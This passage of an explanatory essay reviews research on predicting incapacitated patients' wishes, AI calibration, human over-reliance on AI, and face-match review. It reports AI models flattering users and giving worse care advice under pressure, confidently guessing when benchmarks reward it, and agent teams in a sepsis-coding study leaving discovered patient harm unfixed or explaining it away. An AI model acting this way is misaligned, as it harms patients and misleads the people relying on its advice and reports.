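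Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin whom the law would appoint, and in several studies physicians did worse than either. The 16 studies showed no overall gain in accuracy from discussing the patient's wishes beforehand. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) lists two studies in which surrogates who had discussed those wishes were more accurate, and a much larger one, with 2,750 pairs, in which discussion made surrogates less unsure but no more accurate.

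Surrogates may make some errors because they picture the illness differently from the person they represent, not because they misjudge that person. In one experiment listed by Clayton and colleagues, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. However, the experiment included only 14 pairs of surrogates and the people they represented.

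Surrogates also make systematic mistakes, often projecting their own wishes onto the patient. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) describes research in which people predicted that others would take about the same risks as they would. When people had to decide for someone else rather than predict, they took fewer risks than they would for themselves and tended to favour whatever was most likely to keep the patient alive. So a wife might correctly predict that her husband would refuse a ventilator and still ask for one for him. In the same team's *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), surrogates believed the decision should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set their own aside.

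Projection works well only for couples who think alike. Suppose that 63% of people want resuscitation if their heart stops, and that spouses' wishes are unrelated. A surrogate who always projects their own wishes onto their spouse will be right 0.63² + 0.37², or about 53%, of the time. A surrogate who knows nothing about the patient and always answers "yes" will be right 63% of the time.

### When most people want the same thing

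Surrogates can predict most patients' wishes correctly simply because most patients want the same thing. In the stroke scenarios of *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates correctly predicted for 96% of 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the patients wanted it, and the surrogates identified one of the five who didn't. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.18 for this choice and −0.02 in another scenario.

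Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if the treatment gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

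*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed older Swiss couples and compared 667 people's guesses about their partners' wishes with the partners' own answers. Almost everyone (94.6%) would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain the capacity to make decisions. A rule that always guesses "refuse" would therefore be right about 95% of the time, whereas the people guessing were right 81% of the time, wrong 8% of the time and otherwise had no idea. But the rule would be wrong about all of the roughly 5% who would want the treatment, while a surrogate might recognise them.

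The couples knew least about matters on which people's preferences differ. They were wrong 42% of the time about how much their partner cared about choosing where to die, although more than 80% thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well.

### A model that predicts resuscitation wishes

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used answers from 1,811 participants in the same Swiss survey programme to train three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation. The simplest used demographic facts, a second used data likely to appear in medical records, and a third added personal values. The best scored 70.6% on participants left out of its training data, and all three did better than the participants' partners.

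The partners were right about 58% of the time, according to Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency physician. The best model did more than twelve percentage points better, but much of that lead may come from partners who said "I don't know". In Meier and colleagues' sample, 27.3% of partners gave the wrong answer about resuscitation. If 58% were right, about 15% didn't answer, and those who did were right about 68% of the time (58 out of 85.3). This is only a rough estimate, because the two analyses cover slightly different groups of couples. It suggests that the model is much more useful than a partner who has no idea, but perhaps only slightly more accurate than one who is willing to guess.

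The model also has to do better than always predicting the most common answer. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 63.3% wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among all 1,811 participants, always predicting "yes" would have come within about seven percentage points of the best model. According to Code & Cure, facts such as age and sex predicted people's answers better than their medical history or stated values did. The model's advantage over partners may therefore come mostly from information about what people of a certain age and sex tend to want, which partners could also use if somebody told them.

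Seeing some of a person's choices can help a language model predict others. In Tina Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, which is now several generations old, did this for patients choosing between treatments, with an accuracy of about 70%. In a further test, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

But more examples don't always help. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's earlier moral choices and found little or no consistent improvement in predicting the rest. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices reached 82% accuracy, or 76% when the answers could include indecision. The choices therefore contained enough information to predict most of the person's other answers, but the language models failed to use it.

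### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Many ethicists consider it disrespectful to predict a patient's wishes from age and sex, even when the prediction is right, because doing so ignores the patient's own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes further training a language model on one person's emails, medical records, social-media posts and questionnaire answers. Doctors and relatives could then use the model to predict what that person would have wanted.

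Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies with a dilemma. If the patient once wrote to a sister about never wanting to live on a ventilator, the family could read that message and wouldn't need the model. The model would make things worse, because training on the message strips away its date, its recipient and any sign that the patient was joking. If the patient never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer in the patient's style, but it will have filled the gap with patterns from other people's writing. It might associate ordering Chinese food and watching horror films with refusing life support. The family could not tell such a guess from an answer based on what the patient had said.

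Marchegiani proposes software that searches the patient's records and shows the relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The relatives and doctors would interpret the passages.

The dilemma is strongest against a model that imitates the patient's voice. It is weaker against prediction in general, because it ignores evidence that is useful but falls short of a clear statement. The 20 choices in *Who Gets the Kidney?* didn't include the answer to the next question, but together they allowed a good prediction of it. A relative who read all 20 might not see the pattern. However, those choices resembled the ones the model had to predict. Nobody has shown that years of shopping records and holiday emails contain a comparable pattern that would predict a patient's wishes about ventilators.

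The defenders want to settle the matter by testing. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), which appeared a month before Marchegiani's paper, Earp and colleagues concede that they haven't yet finished and tested a detailed prototype. They point to a study in which a language model given interviews with people predicted many of their attitudes with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani answers that the model in that study could consult the interview directly, whereas a model trained on years of scattered messages would probably do worse. That objection concerns one technique, and software could instead search the messages for relevant passages and give them to both the family and a predictive model.

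No test can fully settle what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues note that the patient may die without ever confirming the choice, and that even a patient who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. As with defendants whom a judge jails, the decision can prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right. Relatives' guesses are just as hard to check, so Earp and colleagues recommend giving relatives and models the same imaginary cases and, where possible, asking people who are about to lose capacity.

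### Approval against interests

A chatbot that advises a conscious user can often tell what the user hopes to hear from the way they tell their story. A sycophantic chatbot gives this wish for approval more weight than the user's interest in good advice. Reward models reinforce this behavior when the people who rate answers prefer agreement.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people. On general requests for personal advice, human answers affirmed what the user had done 39% of the time, while the models' answers did so about 86% of the time on average. (The paper describes the models' rate as "47% higher", which would normally mean about 57%, but its chart shows a gap of 47 percentage points.) These rates leave out answers that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly criticised the user. The human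 answers came from newspaper-style columnists and the writers of popular Reddit replies, who may be blunter than a friend would be.

The models also judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human figure is 0% only because Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose top-voted verdict was that the writer was at fault. Individual readers would have sided with some of the writers too, so the results show that models often contradict a popular verdict, but not how much more often they do so than one person would.

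Two experiments with 1,604 people tested the effects of such affirmation. In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In the second, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either an affirming or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects in the first experiment were two to three times as large.

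Participants who received affirming answers nevertheless rated them 9% higher for quality than the others rated the critical answers, and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. The two groups described their chatbots as objective about equally often. Users therefore give higher ratings to the behaviour that made people less willing to repair a relationship.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the team told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Such harsh criticism may have made people doubt themselves, which could explain part of the difference. No group talked to a friend or a balanced chatbot. In the second experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

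### When the user isn't the patient

Agreeing with a user can also harm somebody outside the conversation. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) presents 450 cases in which a simulated user asks for advice about an elderly parent, a child or an animal. In one version, the user asks neutral questions. In another, the user keeps asking for a treatment that is worse according to clinical guidance. The table shows how often models that had given appropriate advice when asked neutrally gave inappropriate advice at some point in a conversation of up to five turns.

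| Model | Neutral questions | User wants worse care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most models at first resisted users who wanted worse care. Claude Sonnet 5 gave these users inappropriate advice in 7% of its first replies, but the share reached 42% by the second reply. In one conversation, it repeated its medical objections to an acid-suppressing drug for a baby who was only spitting up, but still offered the drug.

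Another language model judged the advice, and it may have exaggerated the effect. In a sample of matched conversations, the user's request raised the failure rate by 47 percentage points by the model's ratings, compared with 20 and 17 points by those of two medical trainees. The simulated users were also unusually persistent. No clinicians faced the same requests, so the test doesn't show whether doctors give in less often.

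For 112 of the cases about elderly people, Mishra and colleagues had either the patient or the patient's adult child make the same request. The request raised the failure rate by 35 points when it came from the patient and by 33 when it came from the child, a difference well within the range of chance. The models rarely asked what the parent wanted or advised the child to ask. They did so in 13% of the replies where they first went wrong and, when they never went wrong, in 18% of their final replies.

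This matters because relatives project their own wishes onto patients. A daughter who does this needs an adviser who asks about her father. A chatbot that goes along with her makes her mistake look medically supported. In the children's cases, telling the models to put the patient's care first reduced Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 57% to 42%.

Models don't give every kind of wish too much weight. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added a sentence about the patient's values to two medical cases, for example that quality of life mattered more than its length. The four models acknowledged the values every time, but their ratings of how aggressive the recommended treatment was moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That is 13–27% of the largest possible change, not the 3–7% given in the paper's text. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved in the direction the patient's values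 implied in every condition that had an expected direction, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so in 62.5% of them.

This was a pilot study with two cases and 104 answers, and no clinician judged how much the advice should have changed. A small change may be right when the medical facts leave little choice. Still, a model's statement that it has considered a patient's values is poor evidence that they affected its advice. Mishra and colleagues' results may differ because their users named a treatment and kept asking for it, while Basu's patients stated a general value once.

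### Is an accurate prediction enough to act on?

When a user is conscious, reading their wish accurately isn't enough to justify acting on it. For example, a parent may sincerely want a useless drug for a baby. An incapacitated adult's own wish carries much more weight, but how sure one must be of it depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose that failing to resuscitate someone who wanted it is four times as bad as resuscitating someone who didn't. By the same calculation as at the junction, doctors should withhold resuscitation only if the chance that the patient wanted it is below 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If a model predicts a 70% chance that the patient would have refused, there is still a 30% chance that they wanted resuscitation, so doctors should attempt it even though the patient probably didn't want it.

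Patients may also care who decides. A man might want his daughter to choose, even knowing that she will sometimes get it wrong, because he trusts her or wants her to have a say. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether people care more about what is decided for them or who decides. A more accurate predictor wouldn't settle that question, though it could be used in line with people's answers if they recorded them in advance.

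In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use them. Some worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen.

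An accurate predictor could make that harder. Critics writing in Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* fear that families and doctors might feel morally or even legally bound to follow the predictor's answer, and so lose the freedom to do what they think is best for the patient. The risk is smaller if the software shows the family a probability and the evidence behind it than if it gives a single answer. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that predicted preferences can also inform judgements about best interests.

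Funer and Hempeler (2026) would rather use AI earlier, to help people write down their wishes while they still can. Prediction could help at that stage too. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that a model draft a person's instructions for the person to check and edit. The patient could then correct a wrong guess in a few minutes, whereas after a stroke there may be nobody who can correct it.

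## Do machines and people notice when they may be wrong?

A doctor who sees that a model is only 60% sure what a patient would want has a reason to ask the patient, if the patient can still answer. This warning helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated person or model that gives 100 answers with 90% confidence each will get about 90 right. One that gets only 75 right is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

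Lowering every figure to 75% would make the calibration perfect, but nobody could tell from it which 25 answers to check. Confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The Brier score takes account of both. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Stating 90% every time scores

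(75 × 0.1² + 25 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.21

and stating 75% every time scores 0.19. Stating 95% for the 75 right answers and 40% for the 25 wrong ones scores 0.04.

### People and models on the same questions

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks and asked them to estimate their number of correct answers before and after each one. One task was to guess what 20 hurried sketches showed. Amateur artists drew them for the study, so those drawings were unlikely to be in the chatbots' training data. Another task was to answer 22 trivia questions with two options each.

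| | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (20)** | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| **Trivia (22)** | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |

Gemini recognised about one of 20 sketches but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. People estimated their scores more accurately after doing the sketches than before, while both chatbots' estimates became less accurate. People had less of an advantage on trivia, where their estimates afterwards were off by 3.7 questions on average, compared with 1.4 for Claude. People's confidence also didn't help distinguish their right trivia answers from their wrong ones, since a right answer was no more likely than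 a wrong one to have the higher confidence. With the sketches, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 79% of the time for people and 76% for ChatGPT.

Newer models are better at recognising when they may be wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and one volunteer on 200 four-option questions. Fifty were about details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The best models mostly stated about 25% confidence in their answers to these, which is the chance of a blind guess being right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores among the models (lower is better), both 0.103, and the volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%.

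Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer had nearly equal confidence scores, but the volunteer's confidence was the better guide to which answers needed checking. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had given every answer the same confidence, equal to their overall accuracy, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying the confidence from question to question improved the volunteer's score by 0.103 and Gemini's by only 0.040. A result from one volunteer, who had a minute per question and internet access, doesn't show how people in general would do.

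Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long found in people. In one test, the models guessed the age at which somebody would die and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years of the correct age. For 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. For one year, their confidence fell to 34.2%, but the true probability fell further, to 9.6%.

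The models that reason before answering stated confidence that matched the true probability much more closely, with a correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.48 for the others. Older comparisons with people are therefore a poor guide to current models. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4's average confidence stayed between 93% and 97% in three question formats, while its accuracy ranged from 78% to 88%. When people had to answer without options, their confidence dropped from about 70% to 56% and their accuracy from 73% to 52%. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also found that three older models were less sensitive to difficulty than people.

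### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a test counts only right answers, guessing raises the expected score from 60 to 70, and the 30 wrong answers lose no points. Training on such a score teaches the model to guess and to present its guesses like any other answer. Users then lose the most useful warning, which is the model declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks reinforce overconfidence in this way. Human raters may add to the overconfidence, because reward models, as we saw, give lower scores to admissions of doubt.

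Deducting a point for each wrong answer reverses the advantage, because guessing then earns 70 − 30 = 40 points and declining earns 60. By the rule used at the junction, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, or more than 90% sure if a wrong answer loses nine points.

Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind AA-Omniscience, uses the one-point penalty for wrong answers. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 9%. When it didn't have the full answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, got 67% right and had a net score of 43 in the company's earlier results, so it gave a wrong answer in nearly three quarters of such cases, though the questions have since changed.

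When Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one only 4% of the time. This figure is of little use on its own, because a model can achieve it by declining to answer nearly every question. In the earlier results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate. A buyer also needs to know how often a model declines and how much it gets right.

### Accepting a wrong answer

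People can also decline to answer, but they do so much less often when an AI offers advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. According to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), access to the advice cut "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The effect was similar whether people asked for the advice or simply saw it on the screen. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made people more careful, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI.

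These experiments show how a machine's errors affect people, but not whether people do better with the machine overall, because the advice was always wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems whose obvious answer is often wrong, and an optional chatbot secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people working alone got about 46% right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. With the chatbot, they got 71% right when it was correct and 31% when it wasn't. Across the three experiments, people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, as Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

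If those rates held regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, having it would raise people's scores as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, since 0.375 × 71 + 0.625 × 31 = 46. People can therefore benefit on average from over-relying on a good system and still do very badly when it fails. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors, and those who enjoyed thinking hard were less likely to.

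The same figures include some under-reliance. When the chatbot could give them the correct answer, people still got 29% of the problems wrong because they didn't consult it or didn't follow it. Doctors who left out a chatbot's good suggestions made the same kind of error. Rejecting advice may also be uncomfortable. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people received advice that contradicted their own judgement. Their confidence fell when the advice appeared to come from AI, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice.

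### Who should check a face match?

Police facial recognition usually relies on a human check. The software searches a database for faces similar to the one in a photograph, and a person decides whether any of them matches. In a 2015 study described in The Conversation's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), the average person made an error in half of these decisions and picked the wrong person 40% of the time.

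To study how a reviewer's ability matters, David Dobolyi and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared their judgements of facial similarity with those of six systems. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that people who scored higher on the test were much more likely to agree with the algorithms. Agreement also sometimes differed between Black and white faces, and the differences varied by system.

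The study measured agreement, so it doesn't show how many false matches a good reviewer would catch. But it does mean that a reviewer who is a weak recogniser may well be wrong to reject a match. A strong recogniser's objection deserves more attention but will come less often. Dobolyi proposes testing reviewers' ability, just as one would test the software. Human error is currently less regulated than software error, according to Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business, where one of the study's co-authors works.

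Police have acted on some false face-recognition matches that they could have ruled out without any skill at comparing faces. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. Hers is among at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face-recognition errors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. People may miss such errors partly because they defer to the software. A government study covered in Biometric Update's *Research volunteers throw humans under the facial recognition bus* found that people went along with an algorithm's judgement of faces more readily than with another person's.

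### Why a second look may add little

A reviewer can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors, which removes 30, but also overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 38. The total rises from 50 to 58. If the system had made 200 errors, the same reviewer would have removed 120 and added 32. Reviewers therefore have to improve as the system does, or they will eventually add more errors than they remove.

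Even a careful reviewer is unlikely to catch a machine's error if they would make the same one, so it matters how often people and machines err on the same cases (error consistency). Face-search software is designed to pick out the people who look most like the suspect, so a false match will usually look convincing to the reviewer too.

The tasks set by Cash and colleagues show that a useful checker must both make different mistakes and know enough to correct the other's. People and ChatGPT tended to do badly on the same sketches, with a correlation of 0.87 between their success rates on each word, so neither would have been much help in checking the other. On trivia, people's success rates had no significant correlation with any chatbot's, but people got only 52% of the two-option questions right, so they had almost no knowledge to correct mistakes with.

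Fluent wording hides errors from people who could otherwise catch them. A colleague who is guessing often hesitates, but a language model can word a guess as smoothly as a fact. Cash and colleagues cite research in which people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to a person who had given the same answer. Readers who rely on tone will therefore check too little when a model is guessing, so it is safer to decide what to check by how much harm an error would do.

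### When does a team beat its better member?

People working alone get 46% of Shaw and Nave's problems right. With a chatbot, they get 71% right when it is correct and 31% when it is wrong. If the chatbot is right half the time, people using it average 51%, practically the same as the chatbot by itself. Someone who always recognised the chatbot's errors, and solved those problems as well as people do alone, would get 73%. The team falls short of this because it can't tell when to use the chatbot's answer and when to use the person's.

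A 2018 face recognition study tested 184 people, including 87 professional face examiners, and found that the best algorithms were about as accurate as highly trained professionals, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Individuals' scores ranged from near chance to perfect. Combining several examiners' responses was more accurate than relying on one, but UNSW (2018), the Australian university where one of the researchers works, reports that combining one examiner with the best algorithm was the most accurate of all. The researchers combined two separate judgements, so the examiner didn't have to decide whether to trust the algorithm.

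A formula shows when this should work. Suppose neither judge is biased, the person's typical error is s times the machine's, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The variance of their average, as a share of the machine's own variance, is

(1 + s² + 2ρs) / 4

Averaging a person's judgment with a machine's can beat the machine alone even when the person is less accurate. If their errors are unrelated, the person's can be up to 1.7 times as large as the machine's. The limit falls to 1.3 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.1 when it is 0.8. Giving the better judge more weight relaxes these limits, but requires knowing which one is better. A team is most likely to beat its better member when both are about equally good, fail on different cases and judge before seeing each other's answer. Ratings are also easier to combine than treatment plans, and the physicians who worked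 with GPT-5.4 did worse than many AI systems alone.

### Do machines catch one another's errors?

Models are poor judges of their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer, right or wrong, when it appeared as their own rather than the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared as the user's but up to 60% when it appeared as the model's. Having a second agent check the answers should therefore help, though an agent built on the same model will share many of the first agent's errors.

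*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models. The main task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching enough cases in the test set would cost at least $1,445 per patient. A lower catch rate is therefore partly a choice between the two goals, not just a mistake.

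Teams of agents mostly made the less safe choice. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, a team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The gap didn't reliably grow with capability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points) on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation.

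With Mythos Preview, agents in teams ran the finished sepsis program on real data less often than agents working alone, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some left the problem to another agent or explained it away. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 points more cases than a team's. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it reduced that gap to 4 points. These behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models tested, labelled the behaviour. It had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

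Having the coders review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the average catch rate by 26 points, though the effect varied across models. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements raised the gain to 32 points and worked most reliably.

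Psychologists call the human version diffusion of responsibility. In the bystander experiments that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, people were less likely to help in an emergency when they believed others could help too. The remedy is also similar. First-aid courses teach people to point at one bystander and tell that person to call an ambulance, because a general appeal may leave everyone waiting for someone else to act.

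People and agents may leave problems alone for different reasons. A bystander may fear looking foolish, or take other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues point to agents' training, which teaches them to follow instructions closely, so an agent assigned one part of a program tends to leave the rest alone. This restraint is useful in other situations, because an agent that makes changes outside its assignment can do damage. No human teams attempted these tasks, so the experiment can't show whether people would have left fewer problems to someone else.
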